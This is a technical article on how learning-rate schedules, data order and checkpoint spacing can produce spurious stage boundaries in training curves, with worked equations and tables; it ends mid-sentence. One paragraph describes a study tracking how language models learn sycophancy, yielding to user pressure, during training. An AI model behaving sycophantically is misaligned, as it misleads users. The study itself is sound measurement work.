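# Spurious stage boundaries in neural network training: learning-rate schedules, data order and checkpoint spacing

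## Training stages and how a boundary can be spurious

A stage boundary is a point in a neural network's training where some measured quantity changes course, so researchers treat the periods before and after it as separate stages of learning. Some boundaries mark the arrival of a new ability. Others are spurious and come from the training recipe or the measurement. For example, an engineer lowered the learning rate, the data changed, or the checkpoints were too far apart to show that a change was gradual. Spurious boundaries can look the same as genuine ones on a plotted curve.

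### One training run from start to end

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies the training of a model small enough to follow closely, with two layers, about 3.36 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

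At each training step the program draws a batch, here 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, and computes the loss: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens has a loss of ln 5,000, or about 8.5 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The program then computes the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters $w_t$ the other way:

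$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate. Most runs use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, but $\eta$ still multiplies the result. One step of this run covers 102,400 tokens, so its 50,000 steps cover about 5.1 billion.

By step 900 the model had learned which token tends to follow which. From then until step 6,500 it learned common longer sequences and began to use a token's position in the passage. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000 it built a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. Hoogland and colleagues found no further significant change in the remaining 33,000 steps. The early part of this order also appears in models other than this small one. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a phase in which predictions follow single-word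 frequencies, and then one in which they follow five-word sequences more closely.

Identifying these stages requires checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, because the final parameters alone don't reveal them. This run saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, 5,000 in all, though most of the analysis used every hundredth step. The steps at which a run saves are called its checkpoint grid. The results also depend on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the initial parameters and the order of the batches. The first four stages appeared with all five seeds. In another developmental study, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the boundaries shifted slightly from seed to seed.

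In one respect this run is unusual. Its learning rate stayed at 0.001 throughout, whereas most large runs follow a schedule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, sets out the common ones. All begin with a warmup, a linear rise from near zero that typically takes 1–5% of the steps in pretraining (the long first part of training, on general text). After that the rate may stay constant, or fall along half a cosine wave from its peak $\eta_{\max}$ to a floor $\eta_{\min}$:

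$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-T_{\text{warmup}}}{T-T_{\text{warmup}}}\right)\right)$$

Here $T$ is the total number of steps. A third option, warmup-stable-decay, holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end.

A learning-rate schedule can include more changes than its name suggests. *MiniLingua* (2025), on a small open model for European languages, reports a warmup-stable-decay run of 715,000 steps. The rate rose to 0.0025 over the first 6,000 steps and stayed there for 40,000. The developers then cut it to 0.0005 because progress had slowed, and lowered it to zero over the last tenth of the run. The schedule therefore changes near steps 6,000, 46,000 and 643,500. If a stage boundary appeared at one of those steps, the schedule would be the first explanation to check.

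### Why researchers look for stages

Most research on the internals of neural networks examines the finished model. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) argues for studying how mechanisms form, because developers who know when a capability arises could watch for the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene during training, before the behaviour is established.

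A more modest use of training stages is to decide which checkpoint to inspect. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks the tendency to yield to a user's pressure through pretraining and the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Some pretraining checkpoints already yielded a great deal, but on different questions from the final model. On a scale where 1 means the final model's pattern, they reached 0.15 at most. An auditor who examined only those checkpoints would learn how much the model yields but very little about which questions it yields on.

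Watching training can also reveal that one ability depends on another. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Its loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Some of its attention heads, the components that draw information from other words, abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. When they added a penalty that suppressed this attention pattern during training, the later grammatical ability did not emerge, which is much better evidence for a stage than a bend in a training curve.

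The standard example of an abrupt change is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". In an ordinary transformer, this takes two heads in successive layers, because an earlier head must first add information to each token about the one before it.

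Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 models during training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a narrow window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the bump, but when the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, in-context learning appeared there too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduces the effect on a simpler task, where accuracy stayed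 near 50% and then rose suddenly to 99.99% as the induction circuit formed.

Olsson and colleagues wrote that the window in which the induction circuit formed did not appear to match any scheduled change. In their small models, however, the transition came at roughly 1–3 billion tokens and warmup ended at 1.5 billion, so warmup could have caused it. The circuit also formed in the run with a constant learning rate and no warmup, between about 0.7 and 1.7 billion tokens, so the change does not require warmup. A single run of a different model cannot show whether warmup affected the timing in the earlier models.

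### Two methods of finding boundaries

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around a checkpoint, meaning how freely the parameters can shift without raising the loss. Around a minimum $w^*$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, $V(\epsilon)$ behaves like $c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $c$ and $m$ are further constants. In simple cases, a direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a flat one adds nothing, so $\lambda$ is rather like a count of the parameters in effective use. To estimate it, Hoogland and colleagues run a noisy sampler near each checkpoint and record how much the loss rises on average. They then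 smooth the resulting curve and place stage boundaries at its plateaus. This approach is motivated by Bayesian statistics, where the preferred region of parameters is the one with the lowest value of roughly $n\ell + \lambda \log n$, for $n$ data points and loss $\ell$. As $n$ grows, the preferred region can jump from a simple one to a more complex one with lower loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that learn from reward. However, gradient training is not Bayesian inference and most checkpoints are not minima, so the theory alone does not show that the plateaus are meaningful. The evidence for that is their match with independent measures of what the model can do.

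Training maps use statistics of the weights. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) computed 14 such statistics for each checkpoint, including the weights' overall size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. This kind of model assumes that the observations come from a system moving among a few unseen states, each with its own typical values. The researchers chose the number of states using a criterion that penalises extra ones. A boundary falls wherever the inferred state changes. The method can detect differences that matter. Over 40 seeds of a small arithmetic task, runs that took a direct path through the map learned the general rule sooner than runs that passed through additional states. But it also produces states when nothing abrupt happens. The researchers describe an image classifier's learning as smooth, yet the map divides it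 into a chain of states that differ mainly in that the weights have grown and spread out. *PolyPythias* (2025) applies such maps to fifty language-model runs.

### What makes a boundary spurious

Whether a boundary is spurious depends on what would happen if we changed the schedule, the data order or the checkpoint grid but kept the same learning problem, meaning the network, the loss and the kind of data. The boundary is spurious if it would disappear, or if it would only move with a corner of the schedule while the model's abilities stayed the same. This can happen in three ways.

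A change in the training recipe may alter how the parameters move. When the *MiniLingua* developers cut the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.0005, every later step became one fifth as long for the same rescaled gradient. A plot of distance travelled against steps would bend at that point even if the gradients had not changed, and the weight statistics behind a training map could bend too. The change in the parameters' movement is real, but it does not show that the model has entered a new period of learning.

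In other cases the parameters change smoothly and only the metric jumps. Accuracy counts a prediction as correct only when the correct token is the model's top choice. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that a model can therefore raise the correct token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 with no gain in accuracy. In their sample run, accuracy rose a little later than the average rank improved, though both changed abruptly. To check their grammar result for this problem, Chen and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones and plotted the curves against the size of the weights instead of the step count, and the breaks remained.

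Sparse checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden or hide a sudden one. The larger models of Olsson and colleagues have about 15 snapshots each, at step numbers that double each time. One snapshot falls at 2.1 billion tokens and the next, in most of these models, at 4.3 billion. Any change between the two looks sudden, however slow it was, and the researchers warn that coincidences among so few points are weak evidence. Aoyama and colleagues note that OLMo, an openly published family of language models, offers a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The earliest trained checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which point the model has probably passed the induction transition, so the checkpoints would not show it.

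These errors need different remedies. Researchers can test a new metric on existing checkpoints, but they need to save more checkpoints if the existing ones are too far apart, and they usually need another training run to check for an effect of the training recipe.

### Real abilities with a recipe-dependent date

Induction heads also supply the hard case. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with many combinations of batch size $B$ and context size $C$ (the number of tokens in a passage), added six published models, and fitted the number of updates before the heads begin to form:

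$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads began to form after about 3,200 updates at a batch size of 16 and after about 970 at a batch size of 128. The smaller batch size therefore took more updates but fewer tokens, roughly 53 million compared with 127 million.

The formula does not fit the two-layer run described above. For a batch of 100 and the same passage length, it gives about step 1,400, but the induction heads developed only after step 8,500. That model was narrower and had a much smaller vocabulary and a different learning rate, so the fitted constants probably apply only to models like those used to fit them. The dependence on batch size is still hard to dismiss, because it held when the researchers repeated six of the configurations with additional seeds.

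Changing the batch size moves the induction boundary, but this does not make the boundary spurious, even if a strict reading of the counterfactual suggests it does. A boundary is spurious only when the recipe or the measurement accounts for all of it, leaving no change in learning to explain. Testing the heads directly can show whether the model acquired something, and the model can have acquired something real even if the recipe determined the step at which it did. The step number should be reported with the batch size and schedule that produced it.

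Sometimes the timing of transitions changes but their order does not. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) studies models that generate sequences by repairing corrupted ones, and argues that they learn which outputs are possible before they learn which are common. Adding a 384-step warmup delayed the first transition to 186.8 million tokens, just before the second, which occurred at 191.7 million by one measure and 255.6 million by another. The order held, but this control used one seed, and a gap of about 5 million tokens is weak evidence that the order holds generally.

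The recipe can even determine whether a stage occurs at all. In Hu and colleagues' arithmetic task, the slow runs passed through states that the fast runs skipped. When the researchers added a normalisation layer and reduced the batch size, the network learned the task about 30 times faster and these optional states disappeared from the map, but the transition from memorising examples to learning the rule remained. Because they changed the network as well as the recipe, this is not a clean test of the schedule. The delays in the original runs were real and belong in a description of those runs, but networks can learn this task without going through such states.

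## The end of learning-rate warmup

Most large runs open with a warmup, which usually ends in the same early part of training in which models acquire their first recognisable abilities. A boundary can appear at the end of warmup simply because the steps stop growing. It can also appear because a rising learning rate makes training unstable and pushes the network into a different part of the loss landscape. (The "warmup" phase that some researchers find in the geometry of a model's internal representations is a separate idea, despite the name.)

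### What the corner does to a measurement

In a linear warmup of $W$ steps to a peak rate $\eta$, the learning rate at step $t$ is $\eta t/W$. Each step moves the parameters by this rate times $u_t$, the gradient after the optimiser has rescaled it. Suppose that $W$ is 1,000, the rate stays at $\eta$ after warmup, and $u_t$ has the same length throughout. Step 100 then moves the parameters a tenth as far as step 1,000, and step 1,100 moves them as far as step 1,000. A plot of the distance moved per step rises in a straight line until step 1,000 and is flat from then on, so it has a sharp corner even though the length of $u_t$ has not changed.

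The same corner is harder to see in the loss curve. In plain gradient descent, a small step lowers the loss by about $\eta_t \lVert g_t\rVert^2$, so for a given gradient the slope of the loss curve is proportional to the learning rate. A plot of the improvement per step has a corner at step $W$, but the loss curve itself has no visible corner there. Similarly, total distance travelled grows as $t^2$ during warmup and linearly afterwards, and the two pieces join smoothly. Whether a researcher sees a boundary at the end of warmup therefore depends partly on whether the plot shows a quantity or its change per step.

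### The cumulative learning rate as a clock

If the learning rate only sets the speed of training, a different time axis can correct for it. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, give the reasoning for gradient descent. When the steps are small, the parameters stay close to a continuous path called gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = -\nabla L(\theta)$$

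Step $t$ advances the flow by a time $\eta_t$, so after $t$ steps the parameters are near the point the flow reaches at time $S(t)=\eta_1+\dots+\eta_t$, the cumulative learning rate. Two runs that start from the same parameters but follow different schedules should pass through the same states at the same values of $S$, though at different steps.

For a linear warmup the sum is easy to work out. During warmup,

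$$S(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\eta k}{W}=\frac{\eta\,t(t+1)}{2W}\approx\frac{\eta t^2}{2W}$$

By step $W$ the sum has reached about $\eta W/2$, and each later step adds $\eta$:

$$S(t)\approx\frac{\eta W}{2}+\eta(t-W)=\eta\left(t-\frac{W}{2}\right)$$

The whole warmup is thus worth half as many steps at the peak rate. Now take an event that needs a fixed cumulative learning rate $S^*$, and let $n=S^*/\eta$ be the number of peak-rate steps that would supply it. Solving for the step at which the event occurs gives

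$$t^*=\begin{cases}\sqrt{2Wn} & \text{if } n\le W/2 \quad\text{(during warmup)}\\[2pt] n+W/2 & \text{if } n\ge W/2 \quad\text{(after warmup)}\end{cases}$$

Increasing $W$ delays an event that falls after warmup by half the increase. If the event falls during warmup, the step at which it occurs grows in proportion to $\sqrt{W}$.

For example, if the peak rate is 0.001 and the event occurs when the cumulative learning rate reaches 2, reaching that total would take 2,000 steps at the peak rate.

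| Warmup length (steps) | Step at which the event occurs | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | no warmup |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | after warmup |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | after warmup |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | exactly at the end of warmup |
| 8,000 | 5,657 | during warmup |
| 16,000 | 8,000 | during warmup |

In the 4,000-step row, an event unrelated to the corner lands exactly on it, so a match in timing does not show that the corner caused the event. A second run with a different warmup would distinguish the two cases. If the warmup shrinks from 4,000 steps to 2,000, a boundary that the corner produces moves 2,000 steps earlier, while an event that follows the clock moves 1,000 steps earlier. An event that depends only on how much text the model has seen does not move. Suppose that induction heads formed at 2 billion tokens in one of Olsson and colleagues' small models, where warmup ended at 1.5 billion.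 If their timing follows the clock, halving the warmup should bring them forward to about 1.6 billion.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Learning to Read Out*, which studies the readout, the matrix that turns a language model's last internal state into a score for every token. They trained models of 31 million parameters with the recipe of Pythia, a family of openly published language models, including its warmup of 1,430 steps. They then decomposed the readout into 8,192 features, each a direction shared by a group of tokens, and recorded the checkpoint at which each feature was largest. When they gave the readout a quarter of the normal learning rate, the median feature peaked at step 128. It peaked at step 64 at the normal rate and at step 32 at four times the rate. This matches the clock, by which $t^*$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ during warmup, so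 a fourfold rate should halve the step number.

Halving the warmup to 715 steps, however, left the median peak at step 64. The clock predicts step 45, but these models had no checkpoints between steps 32 and 64, so a shift of that size in a single event would not have been detectable. The checkpoint spacing may not explain the whole result, though, because the distribution of peak steps did not change either. If thousands of features peak at scattered times, an earlier schedule should move some of them past a checkpoint. With one run per condition, the experiment supports the clock for changes in the readout's learning rate but does not settle its prediction for warmup length.

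### Why the clock is only approximate for Adam

Total learning rate is only a first approximation to a training clock, even where it works. Luo and colleagues found that runs with the same total tend to end at similar losses, but the differences are too large to neglect. Gradient flow leaves out the noise from small batches and assumes steps too short to overshoot.

Adam also has a continuous counterpart, as Luo and colleagues note, but it rescales each gradient using running averages taken over steps, not over cumulative learning rate. A common setting averages the squared gradients over roughly the last 100 steps. Those steps add very little cumulative learning rate at the start of warmup and much more at the end, so two runs with the same $S$ can still rescale the next gradient differently.

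The length of $u_t$ also changes during training. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, studied small GPT models trained with two optimisers, Lion and AdamW (a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step). They argue that $u_t$ is too large at the start, so that early updates turn the weight vectors through large angles, and that warmup helps by keeping $\eta_t u_t$ small. When they changed the optimiser to normalise $u_t$ directly, the models needed much less warmup or none. A unit of learning rate therefore produces more movement at the beginning of a run than later, and a clock that counts all units equally will misdate the earliest events.

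Ranking two runs by the clock can even put them in the wrong order. On the clock, a run without warmup gains a lead of $W/2$ steps over one with warmup and keeps it. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) compared training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with warmup over 5% of the run and with no warmup. It reports that the run without warmup was stable and improved faster at first, but then fell behind, and the gap in loss never closed. This means warmup changed the path of training as well as its speed.

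### The curvature limit

One reason is that a high learning rate restricts which parts of the loss landscape a network can occupy. Take a single parameter $x$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hx$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta h x_t=(1-\eta h)\,x_t$$

The error shrinks only if $1-\eta h$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $h<2/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on the curvature $h$ is 20. With a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the error by $-0.5$, so the parameter overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is $-1.5$, and after ten steps the error is 58 times as large.

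A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and the largest, called the sharpness, matters most (formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). As the learning rate rises during warmup, the limit on the sharpness falls. In a 1,000-step warmup to a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 200 at step 100, 40 at step 500 and 20 at step 1,000, where it stops falling. A plot of the limit therefore has a corner at the end of warmup, and so will a plot of the sharpness if the sharpness is held at the limit.

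Unlike the single parameter, a network that crosses the limit doesn't usually diverge. When the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, the loss rises and the larger movements carry the parameters into a flatter region. The sharpness then drops below the limit, and the loss can fall again. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, call such an episode a catapult and conclude that a main purpose of warmup is to move the network gradually into regions flat enough for the peak rate.

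Their experiments tracked sharpness during warmup in small networks trained with plain gradient descent and with Adam. In some networks, the sharpness would rise by itself at a low learning rate. Warmup counteracted this rise: the sharpness repeatedly crossed the falling limit, dropped and climbed again as the learning rate increased. In other networks, the sharpness fell by itself from the start, and warmup reduced it further. The learning rate then had to rise fast enough for the limit to catch up with the falling sharpness. After each catapult, it had to rise considerably further before the next, so there were only one or a few well-separated catapults. In a third group, the sharpness stayed roughly constant until the limit reached it.

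These regimes affect the training curve differently. Repeated crossings keep the sharpness near $2/\eta$ throughout warmup, so it stops falling when warmup ends. An isolated catapult produces a bump in the loss before warmup ends, and raising the learning rate more slowly could delay or remove the bump. A researcher who looked only at step $W$ would miss this artefact.

For Adam the relevant quantity is the sharpness after Adam's rescaling of each parameter, known as preconditioned sharpness. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive its limit with weight decay of strength $\gamma$:

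$$\lambda_{\max}=\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

Here $\beta_1$ sets how strongly Adam averages over past gradients. At the common value of 0.9, the last factor is 19. A learning rate of 0.001 then gives a limit of about 38,000, compared with 2,000 for plain gradient descent.

In GPT-style models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule at three learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate fell. On a plot, this would look like three stages of training, with boundaries exactly where the engineers had changed the schedule. The same pattern appeared in the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss, a measure that takes less compute because it needs only five or six evaluations of the loss.

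Pressure on curvature could in principle also affect estimates of the local learning coefficient, but it can't explain the plateaus that Hoogland and colleagues found at a constant learning rate.

A warmup that is much too short has a visible effect on the loss. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained Llama-2 models of 93 and 170 million parameters with only 16 steps of warmup, at peak rates from about 0.0005 to 0.008. In every setting the loss reached a plateau near the end of warmup, and higher peak rates also produced higher spikes. According to their analysis, the loss stalls because the steps are nearly too long for the landscape. The guaranteed loss reduction from a step is proportional to $\eta(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the largest preconditioned curvature along the step, and this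 goes to zero as $\eta$ approaches $2/\Lambda$. On a loss curve, a stall followed by renewed descent could easily be mistaken for a boundary between two stages.

Zhou and colleagues found that the sharpness of their models started high and then dropped steeply, and they contrast this with earlier reports that sharpness rises during training. They may disagree with Kalra and colleagues less than it appears, because Zhou's group tracked ordinary sharpness over the first part of training, whereas Kalra's group describes a rise in preconditioned sharpness that usually follows an early fall. Whether sharpness rises or falls, a high peak rate needs a longer warmup. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, the best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak rate up to about 0.004, but this relationship no longer held at 0.008.

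### How long the effect of warmup lasts

If warmup only delays training or prevents early instability, its influence should fade soon after the learning rate becomes constant. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, tested this by varying both warmup length and peak learning rate. They trained Llama-style models of about 60, 100 and 350 million parameters with AdamW for 128,000 updates of 131,072 tokens each. Across 33 combinations of model size and peak rate, peak rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.008 and linear warmups from 0 to 64,000 updates. The rate stayed constant after warmup, so later schedule changes could not confound the comparison. They measured loss on held-out text, which does not directly show when particular abilities appear.

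In the best runs, warmup lasted 30,000, 50,000 and 40,000 updates for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. This was 23%, 39% and 31% of the run, compared with the usual 1–5%. Peak learning rates were 0.004 or 0.005. The long warmups did more than prevent training from failing, since the shortest warmup that allowed training to succeed was often far shorter than the best one.

The best length also depended on when the researchers compared the runs. These are the results for the smallest model, counting only warmups that had already ended:

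| Peak learning rate | Best warmup at update 8,000 | At 32,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| 0.001 | 128 | 768 | 1,500 |
| 0.005 | 768 | 4,000 | 30,000 |

The exact numbers deserve little weight, because several warmup lengths often came within 0.005 nats of the best. But at high peak rates there is a clear trend: a run with a longer warmup starts out worse and later overtakes one with a shorter warmup. This can happen well after both have reached the same constant rate, and neither schedule changes at the crossing. A plot of the difference between two such runs would therefore have a turning point caused by the difference in warmup thousands of updates earlier.

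Topollai and Choromanska explain the reversal with the same quadratic loss that gives the curvature limit. A step at rate $\eta_t$ multiplies the loss in a direction of curvature $h$ by $(1-\eta_t h)^2$. If $\eta h$ at the peak rate is 0.1 in a flat direction and 1.9 in a sharp one, a step at that rate multiplies the loss by 0.81 in both. Over a linear warmup, the average factor per step is 0.90 in the flat direction, so warmup slows progress there. In the sharp direction the average is only 0.12, because the rising rate passes through values at which a single step removes nearly all the error. Warmup speeds up progress in every stable direction where $\eta h$ exceeds about 1.28 at the peak, and a higher peak rate puts more directions in that range.

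Taken literally, this cannot account for a warmup of 30,000 updates, since a hundred steps at a factor of 0.12 would wipe out the error in the sharp direction. The formula the researchers fit to their loss curves therefore assumes that the error decays at many different slow rates. They also describe how batch noise leaks error from sharp directions into flat ones. Larger steps leak more, and error in a flat direction takes a long time to remove. In a worked example with two directions, warmup made the loss worse until step 25 but eventually reduced it to about a quarter of the loss without warmup. This leakage seems a better explanation for a lasting effect, though the example is far simpler than a language model.

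The lasting benefit does not come from the corner in the schedule. Topollai and Choromanska repeated part of the experiment with warmups that level off gradually, without a corner at the end, one along half a cosine wave and one along a parabola. At the highest peak learning rate tested, the best warmup length still grew as training went on, to 15,000 updates for the half-cosine and 50,000 for the parabola. The half-cosine has the same cumulative learning rate as a linear warmup of the same length, so in principle it could serve as a test for artefacts. A boundary that depends on the corner should soften or vanish under the half-cosine, while an event after warmup whose timing depends on cumulative learning rate should stay at the same step.

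To see how long the effect could last, the researchers trained the 100-million-parameter model for up to a million updates, with batches a quarter of the usual size. Two of the schedules they compared were a warmup of 1,000 updates and one that took up a tenth of the run, which here means 100,000 updates. The losses at the end were:

| Peak learning rate | Warmup of 1,000 updates | Warmup of 100,000 updates |
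|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.339 |
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.340 |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.314 |

The difference was still there 900,000 updates after the longer warmup had ended. Cumulative learning rate does not explain it well. By that measure, the run with the longer warmup is about 50,000 updates behind, which at this point in training should raise its loss by only about 0.002 nats. At the lowest peak rate its loss was 0.028 nats higher, more than ten times as much, and at the two higher peak rates its loss was lower than that of the other run. Plotting runs with different warmups against cumulative learning rate may align early events, but it will not make their loss curves coincide.

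Lowering the learning rate at the end of training did not erase the effect either. Topollai and Choromanska reduced the rate to zero over 5,000 updates, starting from each of five points between updates 8,000 and 128,000 in the 100-million-parameter runs. In 22 of 30 comparisons, the warmup with the lowest loss before this decay also had the lowest loss after it. In the other eight, a longer warmup had the lowest loss after the decay.

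## Learning-rate decay and batch-size changes

In a warmup-stable-decay run, the loss falls slowly for most of training and then steeply once the learning rate starts to fall. After the first few thousand steps, this bend is often the clearest boundary on the plot. Most of the drop occurs because smaller steps reduce the effect of gradient noise. The gradient of a small batch differs randomly from the gradient over all the text, and the larger the steps, the further this noise keeps the parameters from the low point they fluctuate around.

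### A quadratic with noisy gradients

Take again a single parameter $x$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, but suppose that each measured gradient is $hx+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$. A step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,x_t-\eta\,\xi_t$$

The average position shrinks by the factor $1-\eta h$ at each step and so ends up at the minimum, zero. The variance $v_t$ around that average does not vanish, because every step adds fresh noise:

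$$v_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)^2v_t+\eta^2s^2$$

The two effects balance when $v_{t+1}=v_t$, which happens at $v=\eta s^2/\big(h(2-\eta h)\big)$. The expected loss above the minimum is then $\tfrac{1}{2}hv$, or

$$\text{excess loss}=\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta h)}$$

With $h=s^2=1$, the excess loss is about 0.026 at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 0.0025 at 0.01. After the rate is lowered, each step removes only about 2% of the remaining difference, which corresponds to a time constant of $1/(2\eta h)$, or 50 steps. The excess falls to 0.011 after 50 steps, 0.006 after 100 and 0.003 after 200. The average position is zero throughout, so the loss drops by a factor of ten without any progress towards the minimum.

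For small $\eta h$, the excess is close to $\eta s^2/4$ whatever the curvature, but curvature affects how fast the excess disappears. A direction with a tenth of the curvature takes ten times as long to settle. A network has many directions with very different curvatures, so we should expect a fast drop followed by a long tail after a cut in the learning rate.

The loss responds to a schedule change with a delay, so a boundary that appears some time after the change can still be its result. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, lowered the learning rate over 100 to 2,000 steps and then raised it again. The loss kept falling for a while after the rate began to rise. When they raised the rate first and then lowered it, the delay was shorter. This may be because parameters respond more slowly when the learning rate is low, as they do on the quadratic, where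 the time constant is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

A cosine schedule removes the same noise gradually, so the loss curve has no sharp bend. Some of the improvement in the second half of the run still comes from the smaller learning rate.

### Larger batches reduce the same noise

Averaging the gradient over ten times as many passages divides its variance $s^2$ by ten. In the example above, with the learning rate kept at 0.1, the excess loss falls from 0.026 to 0.0026, almost the same drop as after a tenfold cut in the rate. The parameter settles in about 5 steps, compared with 50 after the rate cut, but each step uses ten times as much text. If we plot the loss against tokens, the two curves nearly coincide.

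Zhou and colleagues compared the two changes in language models. At the same point in training, they either multiplied the batch size by 16 or divided the learning rate by 16, and the validation loss curves were very similar wherever they made the change. Dividing the learning rate by 4 and multiplying the batch size by 4 gave nearly the same curve, but dividing the learning rate by 4 alone gave a noticeably different one. The matching schedules all had the same ratio of learning rate to batch size.

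*Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) proves that lowering the learning rate and enlarging the batch are equivalent for plain stochastic gradient descent on noisy linear regression. The exchange is different for Adam, which rescales the gradient. When noise dominates, doubling the batch shrinks the typical gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the rescaling cancels that shrinkage. The paper's rule for such optimisers is therefore to multiply the learning rate by $1/\sqrt{2}$ and double the batch wherever an ordinary schedule would halve the rate. In models of 150 to 600 million parameters, this rule matched a cosine schedule with the same amount of computation and took about 36% less time.

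These two results disagree on how large a batch increase is equivalent to a given learning-rate cut. By the *Seesaw* rule, a batch 16 times as large should act like a learning rate cut to a quarter, but in Zhou and colleagues' runs it acted like a cut to a sixteenth. The equivalence may depend on how far noise dominates the gradient. Anyone testing a boundary by swapping one change for the other would have to measure the equivalence first.

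There is clearer evidence that a run can get the benefit of decay without lowering the learning rate. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) describes a 50-million-parameter model, trained on a billion tokens at a constant learning rate with a growing batch, that did about as well as models trained with cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules. A researcher who checks only the learning rate could miss the cause of a drop in loss in such a run.

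### The river-valley account

In the quadratic, there is nothing left to learn once the average position reaches the minimum, but a language model near the end of training is usually still improving. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a loss landscape shaped like a steep-sided valley, with a river along its floor that slopes gently downwards. Noise bounces the parameters between the hillsides while the average gradient carries them downstream. A high learning rate moves them downstream quickly but keeps them high above the river. When the rate falls, they sink towards the river, and progress they made much earlier shows up in the loss.

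A two-parameter example shows how the loss curve can mislead. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2-cy$ with $c=0.01$, and let gradient noise with variance 1 act only on $x$. The river is the line $x=0$, and each step lowers the river part of the loss, $-cy$, by $\eta c^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.002 over 200 steps. If the rate then drops to 0.01, the river part falls by only 0.0002 over the next 200 steps, but the hillside part, $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, falls by 0.023. The total loss therefore falls about 12 times as much as in the previous 200 steps, although progress along the river is only a tenth as fast.

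In Wen and colleagues' general version, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest direction of the landscape. They prove that after $k$ steps at a constant rate $\eta$, the expected loss of a model with $d$ parameters is approximately

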